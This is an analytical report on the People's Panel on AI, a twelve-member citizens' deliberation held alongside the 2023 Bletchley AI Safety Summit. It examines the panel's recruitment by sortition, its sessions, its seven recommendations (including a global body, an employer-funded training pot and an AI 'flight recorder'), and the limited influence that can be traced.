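# The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 Bletchley summit: how it was run, what it recommended and what came of it

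## Why the Panel was convened and how it was run

The People's Panel on AI was a small group of randomly selected members of the public who spent four days in London, from 31 October to 3 November 2023, learning about artificial intelligence and discussing how governments and companies should handle it. Connected by Data, a British campaign for communities to have a say over the data and AI systems that affect them, convened it to coincide with the AI Safety Summit, the UK government's invitation-only meeting on advanced AI at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Panel did not attend the Summit, but its members watched recordings from Bletchley Park and went to sessions of the AI Fringe, a separate series of public events in London and around the UK. They presented seven recommendations on the last afternoon. The organisers called the exercise a deliberative review, a form of public deliberation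 in which people learn about an issue, discuss it with a facilitator and reach considered views in response to a particular event.

### A summit for about a hundred people

The UK government wanted a small summit on a narrow subject. Its *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It focused on two dangers: misuse, such as in a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government accepted that AI also brings misinformation, discrimination and job losses, but thought these were better handled in other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and through each country's domestic policy. It argued that a focused two-day discussion needed a limit of around 100 participants.

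According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Summit, said that the venue was small. He also said that only companies building the most powerful models would get a corporate seat, so that they would face proper scrutiny. In a speech on 26 October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, defended the attention to extreme risks, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over them now but that the consequences would be very serious if they came about.

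These are reasonable grounds for keeping a meeting small, but they do not explain why the public had so little part in the preparations. The government offered a question-and-answer session on X on 2 October, another on LinkedIn on 16 October, and a livestream of the keynote speeches. A member of the House of Lords pointed out in City AM (*Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*) that the two online sessions were the only open elements of the pre-Summit engagement, and called for experiments with citizens' assemblies. The minister for AI had answered the peer's question on the subject by citing two earlier consultations, each with a little over 400 responses.

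The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) counted 24 events with business, charities, researchers and the media, and described the programme as a "truly inclusive public dialogue". Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director, disagreed. He wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that the events had involved few if any direct discussions with members of the public, yet the summary included the claim that public "scepticism and fears" were holding back adoption and that more communication about AI's benefits was the remedy. His point about who took part is strong, but his point about fears needs qualifying, because officials had stated that they were recording participants' views and not government policy, and elsewhere in the summary they noted calls to hear from the public.

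On Monday 30 October more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the Summit was "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign. Cantwell-Corn's announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, includes the text. The signatories objected to the guest list, which left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also thought the agenda dwelt on remote existential risks when algorithms were already being used to fire people and unfairly profile loan applicants. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported the same complaints and Sunak's defence.

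The letter's signatories were partly right about the guest list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) named 46 academic and civil society bodies, including two of the signatories, the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. It did not include any trade unions or Connected by Data.

Helena Hollis, a researcher at Connected by Data, described the Panel as partly a response to the Summit's narrow focus, according to Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*. The signatories, however, had asked for seats for the communities most exposed to harm from AI. The Panel's members were chosen by lottery, which produces a cross-section of the population. Those communities appear in it roughly in proportion to their size, or perhaps not at all if the group is very small.

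Connected by Data, which convened the Panel, published its criticism of the Summit on the Monday and welcomed the Panel to London on the Tuesday. Having taken such a public position, it had an obvious interest in what the Panel would conclude, so it is important that other organisations chose the members and ran the discussions.

### Six weeks from design to delivery

The project took six weeks from design to delivery, according to Connected by Data's (2024) account of a later public discussion. Counting back from the final presentation puts the start of work in the second half of September, when the Summit's dates and subject were already fixed.

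Hopkins Van Mil, a social research company that specialises in public dialogue, designed and facilitated the deliberation. The company's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) announced in October that 12 people would attend and discuss Fringe events and then produce a public verdict. The Sortition Foundation, a not-for-profit organisation that runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies, recruited them. The Mozilla Foundation was the anchor funder. Money also came from the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, and from the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, paid for an independent evaluation.

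An advisory group included people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Kavli Centre and Milltown Partners, the consultancy that ran the AI Fringe. Milltown's involvement was useful because the Panel needed access to Fringe sessions and rooms near them, but it also meant that a host of the events under review was advising on the review. Mozilla's role was similarly mixed, since it paid for much of the exercise and one of its staff briefed the members on their first day. None of this shows that anyone steered the Panel, but the small number of institutions involved is relevant to judging its independence.

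The Panel was run quickly so that it could report in the week when ministers, companies and journalists were all talking about AI. A citizens' assembly that reported in spring 2024 would have missed that week. The schedule left less time to recruit, to find a balanced set of experts and to let members think between sessions. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, at first feared that the pace was too fast for proper deliberation, but she later dropped that worry.

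### What twelve people from an opt-in list can represent

Sortition means choosing participants by lottery instead of by election, appointment or open sign-up. Organisers usually post invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses, then hold a second lottery among the people who reply. They constrain this second lottery to produce a stratified sample, which matches the population on characteristics such as age and region. The Sortition Foundation's *Sortition Services* (2025) gives a figure of 15,000 households for an assembly of 50. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the Citizens' Jury?*, the Foundation wrote to 7,000 addresses in England to recruit 34 people for that jury.

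The Foundation recruited the People's Panel from an opt-in list of potential participants rather than through a mail-out. It sent information to the list, more than 490 people expressed an interest, and a stratified random draw picked 12 of them, according to Davies in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*. The short timetable probably explains why the Foundation used the list, although Davies did not give a reason.

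*Let's give people power over AI*, by Tennison and Davies, lists the seven characteristics used in the draw: age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, and the region, rural or urban setting and level of deprivation of each person's home area. The 12 people chosen were evenly split by gender and aged from 22 to 70. Some felt able to explain how AI works, and others had never thought about it. Their backgrounds included engineering, caring, the civil service and running a tearoom. Including familiarity with AI was sensible because a call for volunteers to discuss AI is likely to attract people who already follow the subject.

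Stratification corrects only for what the organisers measure. People on an opt-in list have already agreed to hear about exercises of this kind, and those who answered were also interested in spending a week discussing AI. They may well have had more free time, more confidence in speaking up or more faith in consultation than their neighbours of the same age and region, and no quota covered these differences. The public participation charity Involve says in *Sortition* that one purpose of civic lotteries is to include people who would not normally put themselves forward, whereas everyone on an opt-in list has already done so.

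Postal lotteries have a milder form of the same problem, because most people ignore the letter. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) lists four basic obstacles to calling such groups representative: biased population lists, small samples, low acceptance rates and the effects of group discussion on what members conclude. An opt-in list makes the first obstacle worse, because nobody outside the list can be selected.

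A panel of 12 can represent a country only roughly. The members were chosen from 490 volunteers, and that selection rate of about 2.4% reflects how many people wanted a place, not how well the volunteers resembled the country. Each member made up about 8% of the Panel, so a minority that forms 4% of the population could have either no member or at least twice its share. The draw could balance each of the seven characteristics separately but not every combination of them, because even two categories per characteristic would produce 128 combinations for 12 seats. It could not, for example, include both older and younger people from deprived rural areas in every region. Opinions are even harder to represent. If one person in 20 holds a certain view, a purely random group of 12 has about a 54% chance of containing nobody who holds it.

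So a vote among the Panel's members would have been worthless as an estimate of public opinion, but the organisers were not seeking one. Davies (2023) argued in *People's Panel on AI: Verdict*, on the Panel's project page, that deliberation can dig deeper than polling by finding out what people think once they have considered a subject. Twelve people with different jobs and histories can raise questions that specialists have overlooked, and can show which arguments persuade people who started out knowing little. The organisers did at times call the members "representative", which overstates what the method supports. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the report that came out of the Fringe, is more careful in its chapter on the Panel: "No one group can speak for the entire public". Larger panels can support somewhat stronger claims. For a People's Panel on digital ID in 2026, the UK government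 planned to recruit up to 120 people through a random mail-out by the same Foundation.

Sources disagree about whether the Panel had 12 members or 11. Davies reported that 12 people met on Zoom in the week before the Summit, but nine days later Davies (2023) thanked 11 by name in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. Tennison and Davies also wrote of 11. Most likely one person dropped out in between, though the organisers' daily bulletins contain no explanation. Losing even one person matters in a group this small, because six women and six men are no longer evenly balanced once someone leaves. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), which draws on 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, includes evidence that some groups drop out more than others, so departures tend to unbalance a panel.

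Accounts of where the members lived differ too. The Kavli Centre (KCESP) wrote that they came from across the UK, but Davies wrote three times during the exercise that they came from across England. Davies's account is more reliable because it comes from the people who arranged the travel. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland therefore had no members on the Panel, although it made a recommendation about AI governance for the whole UK.

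### From the first call to the last morning

Most of what is known about the sessions comes from bulletins that Connected by Data sent out during the week. They are vivid and detailed, but they contain the organiser's selected observations rather than transcripts.

The members first met on Wednesday 25 October, in a two-hour Zoom call. Some had used ChatGPT to plan holidays or worked with AI in their jobs, while others had never knowingly used it. Before hearing from any expert, they listed what was on their minds: healthcare, social media algorithms, manipulated information, reliance on machines, safety and employment. This was a good use of a short call because it recorded their early concerns for comparison with later ones. When asked for one word about AI, members offered "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". Tennison and Davies later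 wrote that fear was the predominant emotion at the start, though these words suggest a more mixed mood.

On Tuesday 31 October the members travelled to London and began with AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. This gave everyone something to contribute, but it also drew the discussion towards everyday technology and away from the frontier systems the Summit was about. In the afternoon they went to the British Library to hear Nick Clegg of Meta and Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*, followed by a discussion of AI safety with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the MP Chloe Smith. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation joined them for an hour of reflection at the end.

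On Wednesday, the most practical day, the members spent the morning trying ChatGPT for themselves. One asked it who the prime minister was, and it answered that, as of January 2022, it was Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year before the session. Davies wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that many members were surprised to learn that such a model has no live knowledge of the world and depends on data from before a certain date. One facilitator observed that understanding the limits seemed to make people more hopeful, and Tennison and Davies likewise concluded that the system became less magical and more like a tool.

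The exercise was effective teaching because the members found the fault themselves. But hope based on a product's limits lasts only as long as those limits do. A chatbot with web search can look up the prime minister, even though its underlying model still has a cut-off date. The Summit's premise was also that future models would be much more capable than the one the members used, so a weakness in the current version was little guide to the risks discussed at Bletchley Park.

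The members also had a private session at the Hopes and Fears Lab, the Kavli Centre's travelling project in which the public talk informally with scientists. They discussed AI in health, work, creativity and truth with researchers who work on AI or study it. A timer marked each conversation; one visitor to the London event mentioned 15-minute turns. In small conversations, people could ask basic questions that they might not put to a speaker on a stage, and members heard different things from different researchers. Members came away with a fairly sober view of AI in medicine. One said that AI learns from existing data, so it cannot do better than a doctor where the data are missing.

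That day the Panel also attended a Fringe session called "Public Voice and AI", where members asked whether the debate was the wrong way round and should start from what is good for society. In the evening they split into groups and wrote their own questions about where people want to live, how they want to work and how to address climate change. The Fringe's organisers had picked the topics and speakers, and its partners ranged from Google DeepMind and Accenture to the British Academy and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The facilitators could not change that programme, and the evening exercise was one way to give members time to say what was missing from it.

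On Thursday the Panel began with a Fringe session on the future of work. The speakers listed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) again included Chloe Smith, along with the head of data and AI ethics at Lloyds Banking Group and researchers from the Institute for the Future of Work. The members then went to the Digital Catapult, an innovation centre, to watch recordings of the previous day's closing plenary, in which the chairs of the Summit's working groups reported their conclusions. This was the members' nearest contact with the Summit. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries present had also agreed on Wednesday to the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of AI. The Panel could respond to what the Summit announced but could not question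 a minister or a company executive there. It learned about the closed discussions from the chairs' reports. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) also gives written summaries of the first day's roundtables.

Back at the British Library, members were able to question an official, Katie Arthur of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AI. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), she sat on a panel of experts with Martin Tisné of Luminate Strategic Initiatives, Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI UK and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. The session covered what government, industry and others should each do about AI governance. Gilbert was also listed for that morning's session on work, and Stilgoe had praised the People's Panel at the Fringe the day before.

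The afternoon ended with a Fringe discussion of democracy. One of the speakers was Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who at the Summit had drawn attention to calls for randomly selected citizens on AI advisory bodies. By then the members had heard several people argue for public participation, and the Panel itself was run by a campaign for it. The bulletins contain no sign that anybody argued against it. This imbalance is the most serious weakness in the programme, because the Panel was about to make recommendations on public participation.

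Before they finished on Thursday, members wrote a "postcard from the future" describing what 2028 would be like if AI had gone well. Connected by Data thought that about six hours of discussion had been enough for members to give informed views. One member, Janet, recalled waking at three in the morning to write down questions for the next day.

On Friday 3 November, the members had only the morning to review how well the Summit and the Fringe had reflected public concerns and to draft their recommendations. At 13:30 they presented the recommendations in about 15 minutes, at Friends House in Euston and online, to an audience that included people from Google, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the trade association techUK. Presenting that afternoon meant the Panel spoke while the Summit was still news, but the members had no chance to reconsider the wording overnight or test a draft on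 someone who disagreed.

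## The seven recommendations and the reasoning behind them

Davies published the Panel's seven recommendations on the day of the presentation, in this order:

1. A global governing body for AI.
2. A system of AI governance in the UK with citizens at the heart of decision making.
3. Awareness raising about AI across society.
4. A safe transition, with training, into a world of work alongside AI.
5. A continued national conversation on AI, which would include retaining the Panel.
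6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency from stakeholders at all times.

Most of the recommendations came with a sentence or two of explanation, and few named anyone who should act. The reasoning behind them comes mainly from the daily bulletins and the Panel's chapter in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*. Connected by Data, which organised the Panel, edited that chapter, so it chose which remarks to print and wrote the text that joins them. According to the AI Fringe report, the members did not agree on every point, but it contains no votes or dissenting notes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all 11 members wanted a new tax, for instance, or some just went along with it.

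### Citizens in global and national governance

Members wanted a global body that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments. They also wanted countries to cooperate on regulation and to include the Global South, the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Only governments acting together could set up the global body. Two days earlier, the governments at Bletchley Park had instead resolved to work through existing international forums, and had accepted that national approaches might differ, when they signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

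The Panel's proposal was ambitious but lacked detail. Members did not specify whether the body could inspect companies and ban products or would only coordinate national regulators. They also did not explain how citizens would get their seats. The Summit recordings may have contributed to their concern for the Global South. Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who chaired a roundtable on international action, said that AI must not become "a province in the Global North", Computer Weekly reported. Connected by Data has since pursued the idea of including citizens in global governance by co-writing a white paper on a citizens' track for the UN's AI talks, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

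For the UK, the Panel proposed roundtables of scientists, ethicists, civil society, academics and industry. The roundtables would give evidence to government and citizens, then work with them on decisions. This is more specific than the global proposal because it gives industry a defined role as a source of evidence, but it is unclear who would make the final decisions. Tennison and Davies later reworded it so that government and citizens would decide together, with the experts only informing them. In the Panel's chapter, Connected by Data instead called for citizen representation in policy formation and "meaningful opportunities for influence", a weaker demand that a government could meet with a well-run consultation. One member seemed to want more: "We need to say, no that's gone too far." Connected by Data accepted in 2024 that this kind of review might give the public a voice without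 making them decision makers.

### Awareness raising and a training fund

The Panel wanted awareness raising in classrooms, homes, workplaces and communities, covering the opportunities as well as risks such as addiction to social media. Members did not specify who should run it, but in the chapter Connected by Data said governments should. This item appears once in the chapter under the wrong number.

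"Awareness raising" usually means a campaign, which doesn't quite fit with what members had discussed on their first day. Davies took from that discussion that trust would come from open conversation and not from a communications campaign, since learning more might lead people to trust some technologies more and others less. The two ideas are compatible if the purpose is to help people judge AI for themselves, and that does seem to be what members had in mind. One member wanted children to learn to tell what is real from what is not, and pointed out that teachers would need time and resources. The same member asked where the money would come from, which the recommendation doesn't specify.

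On work, the Panel proposed a "tax pot" for training and retraining, funded by employer contributions, so that nobody would be left behind. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023), who spoke at the previous day's Fringe session on work, described large gaps between regions and in skills, and quoted another speaker as saying that people and companies were asking themselves, "Is all of this up to me?" An employer-funded scheme is one answer to that question, because workers would not have to pay for their own retraining. One attendee at the Panel's presentation singled out this recommendation as specific and tangible.

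The proposed retraining fund is only an outline. Members left open which employers would pay, how much, who could claim and who would run it. The most important choice is what to tax. Since 2017, the UK's apprenticeship levy had charged larger employers 0.5% of their pay bill above an allowance. If the new fund worked in the same way, a company that replaced staff with AI would pay less into it. Ignoring the allowance, if a call centre cut its pay bill from £10 million to £6 million, its contribution would fall from £50,000 to £30,000, just as its former staff needed retraining. A charge on redundancies would avoid this, but officials would have to work out which job losses AI had caused or charge for all of them. A charge on AI spending would be simpler, but it would also discourage uses that help workers.

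Eligibility is a similar difficulty, because members had worried about job losses among people who write scripts and make films, and many of them are freelancers with no employer to contribute for them. Tennison and Davies left the fund out of their later list, so readers of that list would not know that the Panel had suggested a way to pay for the transition.

### Keeping the Panel and starting from human needs

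Members argued for a continued national conversation by comparing themselves to jurors, whom society already trusts with life-changing decisions. Someone had told them during the week that AI is too complicated for ordinary people, and the comparison is a good reply because jurors weigh expert evidence without being experts. It is a weaker argument for keeping the same Panel. A jury hears two opposing sides, answers a narrow question and then disbands. A standing group would cover the whole subject and gradually learn much more about AI than the public it was drawn from. New panels, chosen by lottery for each question, would be closer to jury service. The members also had a personal stake in recommending that the Panel continue. This was still the easiest recommendation to begin acting on, and they went on to meet monthly on Zoom, according to Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin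 7* (2024).

The call for inclusive collaboration is the vaguest of the seven recommendations. It specifies no institution, deadline or action, and almost anyone could agree with it. Yet the discussion behind it was among the richest of the week. Members applied their question about starting from the good of society to the creative industries, asking whether faster scriptwriting was worth having if it led to job losses or left less room for creativity. Davies also recorded a comment that a use of AI that is good in the public sector could be dangerous in the private sector. Helena Hollis of Connected by Data later gave a practical reason for starting from people's lives. She told a conference covered by Computer Weekly that only certain people can answer a question about what AI can do, but anyone can answer a question about what sort of life they want.

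Editing also changed the emphasis of this recommendation. In the chapter, Connected by Data called it the Panel's "primary challenge" to governments and added that AI should not serve industry priorities alone. The members' wording does not mention industry, and Davies's list gives no sign that they ranked their recommendations.

### A flight recorder for AI models

On transparency, the members suggested a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. It would protect intellectual property, but its contents could be shared openly when things go wrong. An aircraft's recorder stores instrument readings and cockpit sound in a casing built to survive a crash. After an accident, official investigators study the data and publish their findings. A commentary in Fortune also calls for a flight data recorder for AI systems in the United States.

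A recorder is a sensible compromise between what two members wanted. One spoke of balancing revenue with honesty towards the public, while the other wanted "full disclosure" of matters such as social media algorithms. A company with a recorder could keep its methods secret in normal times but couldn't hide them after an accident. That is less than the transparency "at all times" in the recommendation's title, but more than the governments had asked for at Bletchley Park, where they only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for managing risks.

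Aviation's system works because the rules on what to record, what counts as an accident and who gets the data are in place before an accident happens. The Panel did not settle any of these for AI. A recorder could log users' questions and the model's answers, or the developer's training data, safety tests and internal decisions. A log of conversations would help explain a single bad answer, but it would also hold a huge amount of personal information, and the Panel wanted to rule out abuse of personal data. Records of the developer's decisions would be more useful for working out who was at fault.

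It also matters who holds the record. A developer could alter or delete its own copy, and a regulator holding copies from every company would be an attractive target for hackers. In the chapter, Connected by Data described a tamper-proof audit trail, which addresses alteration but not who would hold the record. It also wrote that investigators and inquiries would have access when it was in the public interest. The members' wording differed on both who would get access and when. If a company's records become open to everyone after a failure, its intellectual property is no longer protected. Limiting access to investigators would protect it better, but the public would have to rely on what investigators chose to publish.

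Deciding when to open the record is probably the hardest part. A system that unfairly turns down loan applicants may harm thousands of people without any single event as obvious as a plane crash. Someone might need to see the record to discover the harm. Regular inspections would help, but then the record would no longer stay sealed until a failure.

### Red lines and penalties

The seven recommendations left out some of the Panel's firmest views. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, listed members' red lines for AI. They thought it should not increase inequality or division in society, profile people in ways that undermine equality, or involve the abuse of personal data. They also thought it should not replace human interaction where such interaction is best for society, or take over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors.

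These differ greatly in how easy they would be to enforce. Parliament could ban AI judges in one sentence. A rule against increasing inequality would require regulators to separate the effects of AI from those of wages, taxes and house prices, perhaps years afterwards. The examples from the courts are useful because they are definite. A Summit roundtable on loss of control had also concluded that people should not hand some decisions to an AI system, but the UK government's summary of it gives no examples.

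Members wanted binding laws with penalties for companies that broke them. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one asked. They looked to the European Union, which was then negotiating its AI Act, and wondered why the UK was not making stronger law of its own. The seven recommendations include governance and regulatory collaboration but don't mention penalties, which made this clear disagreement with government policy less prominent. The demand may have been dropped because members had one morning to turn four days of discussion into a short list.

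### A postcard from 2028

Members described what they hoped to gain from AI in a "postcard from the future". In their 2028, education had made the future less frightening and AI provided individual lessons. Cancer research had advanced and prescriptions were automated. Farmers used AI to plan crop rotation, which improved harvests and reduced hunger. People could choose automated cars, and those with limited mobility had regained some independence. AI detected harmful online content, and breaking the law on such content had serious consequences. People worked "smarter, not harder", spent less time in front of screens and did not forget those who had lost their jobs, as Connected by Data reported.

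The members' hopes show that they wanted more than protection from harm. But the facilitators had asked them to imagine that AI had gone well, so the hopes were not a forecast, and their cheerful tone is no evidence that the members had stopped worrying. Some of the hopes also depend more on politics than on AI. Members imagined that AI would make housing affordable by analysing land use and supporting better inheritance policies, but a government would still have to allow the building and change the tax rules.

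Ministers at Bletchley Park held their own discussion of the years to 2028 on the same day. They also talked about medicine and public services, and agreed on the need to invest in skills, according to the UK government's summary. Their priorities were international cooperation and trust in the technology, while the panel's members described daily life: travel, homes, working hours and time away from screens.

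### What members thought of the Summit and the Fringe

In their review of the week's events, members were glad to have heard about creative industries, education, jobs and elections, and about the need for regulation. They welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's recognition of AI safety. They also welcomed comparisons with safety in the nuclear and airline industries, which must have come from speakers, since the Declaration contains none. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, had mentioned nuclear regulation at the Summit. Members were also pleased to learn that not everyone thinks AI is a good idea.

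The panel members wanted to hear more about climate, the power of technologists, current harms (particularly from social media), and how citizens should be involved. They also wanted "practical safety systems" to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, so they wanted attention to both current and remote risks. This last request is striking because the week had begun with smart speakers and food delivery apps, and the open letter to Sunak had criticised the Summit for dwelling on remote dangers.

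The Summit had discussed several of these subjects. One roundtable concluded that the latest models made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. It called for government action and testing but admitted that people were only beginning to understand what adequate safeguards would be, so the members were right that practical measures were scarce. Other roundtables warned about concentrated power and suggested including a cross-section of citizens on government advisory boards. On climate, members had asked whether the current path of AI use was sustainable, but the published summaries describe AI only as a source of solutions.

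The Panel did not fill all these gaps either. Its recommendations do not mention climate or weapons, and a flight recorder could not prevent a biological attack because it is used only after something has gone wrong.

### How industry and civil society compared

*Perspectives from the AI Fringe* includes chapters from industry and civil society on many of the same questions. Faculty, an AI company, edited the industry chapter, and the Ada Lovelace Institute edited the civil society one.

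| Subject | People's Panel | Civil society | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Binding rules with penalties | New primary legislation and stronger regulators | Rules for each context, developed closely with industry |
| Work | Training fund paid for by employers | Public investment in skills and a bill on AI at work | Digital skills and visas for skilled staff |
| Public role | Citizens at the heart of decisions | Participation in policymaking and public bodies | Ways for the public to get involved and scrutinise AI |
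| Transparency | Record opened after failures | Compulsory openness about uses and effects | Clear information built into products |
| International | New global body that includes citizens | Global standards, with the UK leading | Globally recognised standards and certificates |

The Panel's views were closer to those of civil society, especially on law. This is weak evidence that the public and campaigners had reached the same view separately, because Connected by Data edited the Panel's chapter and contributed to the civil society one. The Institute for the Future of Work, which also contributed to the civil society chapter, had supplied one of the experts who spoke to the Panel's members. The training fund is better evidence of independent thinking, since neither of the other chapters contains a proposal to charge employers.

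Industry agreed with the Panel more than the table may suggest. Companies also wanted clear rules, a right to redress for people affected by AI decisions and more attention to present-day effects. But they hoped that better public understanding would speed up adoption and make the government less reliant on "one-size-fits-all" regulation, while the Panel's members wanted strict rules as well as public understanding.

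The industry contributors also wrote that existential risks, though important, "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". The Panel's request for safeguards against weapons of mass destruction is a reason to doubt this, because members of the public who cannot design safeguards can still ask the government whether any exist, and vote accordingly.

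## How the exercise was assessed and what influence can be traced

The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation of the Panel, and Connected by Data published it on the project's website. The assessments below come from bulletins, articles and public talks, not from the evaluation itself. Most are the opinions of people who ran, funded or sat on the Panel. They may well be right, but few of them had much reason to look for faults.

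The evaluation also came early. Davies, writing before 6 December 2023, expected it the following week. An evaluator on that timetable could judge how well the sessions ran, but not whether anyone later acted on the recommendations. One of the Institute's associate directors, Octavia Reeve, also sat on the Panel's advisory group, so the Institute was not a complete outsider.

Connected by Data published one remark the evaluator made on the Thursday of the exercise. The evaluator thought the project was "really pushing the boundaries of public deliberation", praised everyone's energy and adaptability, and was keen to see how the team would draw things together the next day. The members had not yet drafted their recommendations, so the praise applies only to how people were working.

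### Speed, understanding and cost

According to Connected by Data, the results "prove" that the public can understand AI quickly, at relatively little cost and with meaningful outcomes.

The claim about speed has the best support. The six-week project produced recommendations on time, and Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, who had at first worried about the pace, later called the exercise "extraordinary". She said she had stuck strongly to the principles of deliberation and was trying to bring "lightning deliberation" into her other work. She also thought the intensity of the week had helped members trust each other. Her change of mind is some evidence, because she had run slower processes and could compare them, although she was assessing her own company's work. The pace probably also explains why several recommendations lacked detail.

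Connected by Data's claim about public understanding was more careful than the word "prove" suggests. It accepted that people may not immediately follow how algorithms are coded, but argued that they quickly grasp what AI does to their own lives. During the week, the members were met with the objection that ordinary citizens cannot understand AI. Eleven people are enough to answer that objection, but they are too few and too self-selected to show how many others would do as well.

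Connected by Data wrote that a deliberative review costs a small percentage of an event's total budget and urged organisers to plan for it. This claim is the hardest to check because it comes without a figure. A small percentage can still be a lot of money, since 2% of a £5 million conference is £100,000. The Panel saved money by being small, doing without a postal lottery and using speakers the Fringe had already found. A review of an event with no public programme around it would probably cost more.

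### From fear to hope

The organisers and facilitators both reported that members became more positive about AI. Tennison and Davies described a move from fear and worry to understanding and hope. A facilitator quoted in the AI Fringe report was more restrained, saying that "a number of participants" left with fewer fears, a more positive attitude and more confidence that they could challenge AI that worked against their interests.

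The members' own accounts vary, and not all describe moving from fear to hope. One said, "I moved from the middle, to be more hopeful". Another told Davies that taking part had left them with a lot of hope. Janet called the week exhausting and said that several members described it as life-changing. According to Computer Weekly, Margaret Colling told the AI UK conference in March 2024 that members had felt excited and empowered. She said she had never expected to hold cohesive opinions on such a technical subject, but "suddenly we were all powerful representatives of our various communities".

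These accounts are good evidence that people found the week worthwhile, but weaker evidence of a general change in attitudes, because the members who speak at conferences afterwards are likely to be the keenest. A firmer test would be to ask every member the same questions before and after the week, and again some months later, when the excitement had worn off.

It is also unclear whether becoming more hopeful should count as a success, since a week of talks by AI enthusiasts might have the same effect. Confidence, which the facilitator mentioned, is a better measure, because a person who can challenge a bad use of AI is better off whether or not they like the technology. Colling's remark about representing communities needs some caution because the members were picked by lottery, and nobody in those communities had chosen them or could replace them.

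### Who paid attention

Influence can mean that people noticed the Panel, that they copied it, or that they made a different decision because of it. The evidence that people noticed it is by far the strongest.

Several people in the audience responded to the recommendations at the presentation on 3 November. Davies reports that Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the members that theirs was the most important AI event of the week for him to attend. He said some of their points were already part of the debate, and thought the crucial one was the need to involve people. Another attendee said that listening to the members had made experts realise how lost in detail they get. These generous reactions came from a friendly audience, and two of the organisations that responded, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute, had helped to fund the exercise.

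Davies asked everyone present whether they could commit to championing any of the Panel's messages, and how they could include the public in their future work. The questions were useful because a specific promise can be checked a year later. The replies that Connected by Data later quoted contained compliments and reflections, but no promises.

The trade association, techUK, did give the members another platform. Davies (2023) reported in *Digital Ethics Summit 2023* that Janet and another member, Sharif, opened its Digital Ethics Summit on 6 December by discussing the process and the recommendations before an audience that included policymakers, lawyers and academics. In January, according to Connected by Data, Janet spoke at a regional conference on AI in education at Truro High School, and several members joined its workshop on technology in schools. The environmental charity Global Action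 Plan mentioned the Panel in its write-up of an event on AI and climate change.

The Panel also had a five-page chapter in the 30-page AI Fringe report, and the report's civil society chapter quoted the Panel's recommendation on putting citizens at the heart of UK decisions. Connected by Data contributed to both chapters. Still, the attention was respectable for 11 people with no office or budget, even if much of it came from organisations that already worked on AI policy or wanted more public participation.

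### Who copied it

In early 2024 Connected by Data tried to turn that attention into a regular practice. In a briefing on the Panel, it asked the organisers of future summits and conferences to run a deliberative review alongside their events, with members of the public from affected communities. It asked sponsors to set aside money for this and to use independent facilitators, and it asked decision-makers to treat the reviews as a key source for their decisions. It also invited anyone interested in running a review to get in touch, so it was promoting a method it hoped to help deliver.

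The best-documented public exercise for a later summit was an online consultation on the agenda of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Thousands of people took part, according to Davies and Tennison (2025) in *The Participatory Turn*. Far more people could contribute than on the Panel, and they did so before the summit, when the agenda could still change, but they did not spend four days together with experts as the Panel's members had. Davies and Tennison did not claim that the Panel had inspired the consultation.

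They wrote that the public consultation and other participatory projects launched in Paris "remained firmly on the margin". They blamed a bias towards technical expertise and the belief that engagement is too slow, complex or costly. The Panel was meant to show that engagement need not be too slow, and by its organisers' account it did so in 2023. If participation was still marginal 15 months later, doubts about speed were probably not the main obstacle.

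Connected by Data had already raised another possible explanation, that the power of deliberation put policymakers off. Reeve had described it as a "high power" process compared with a survey, because participants weigh evidence and reach a judgement. The explanation is plausible, since a minister can quote a survey selectively but would find it awkward to convene a group, give it evidence for a week and then reject its conclusions.

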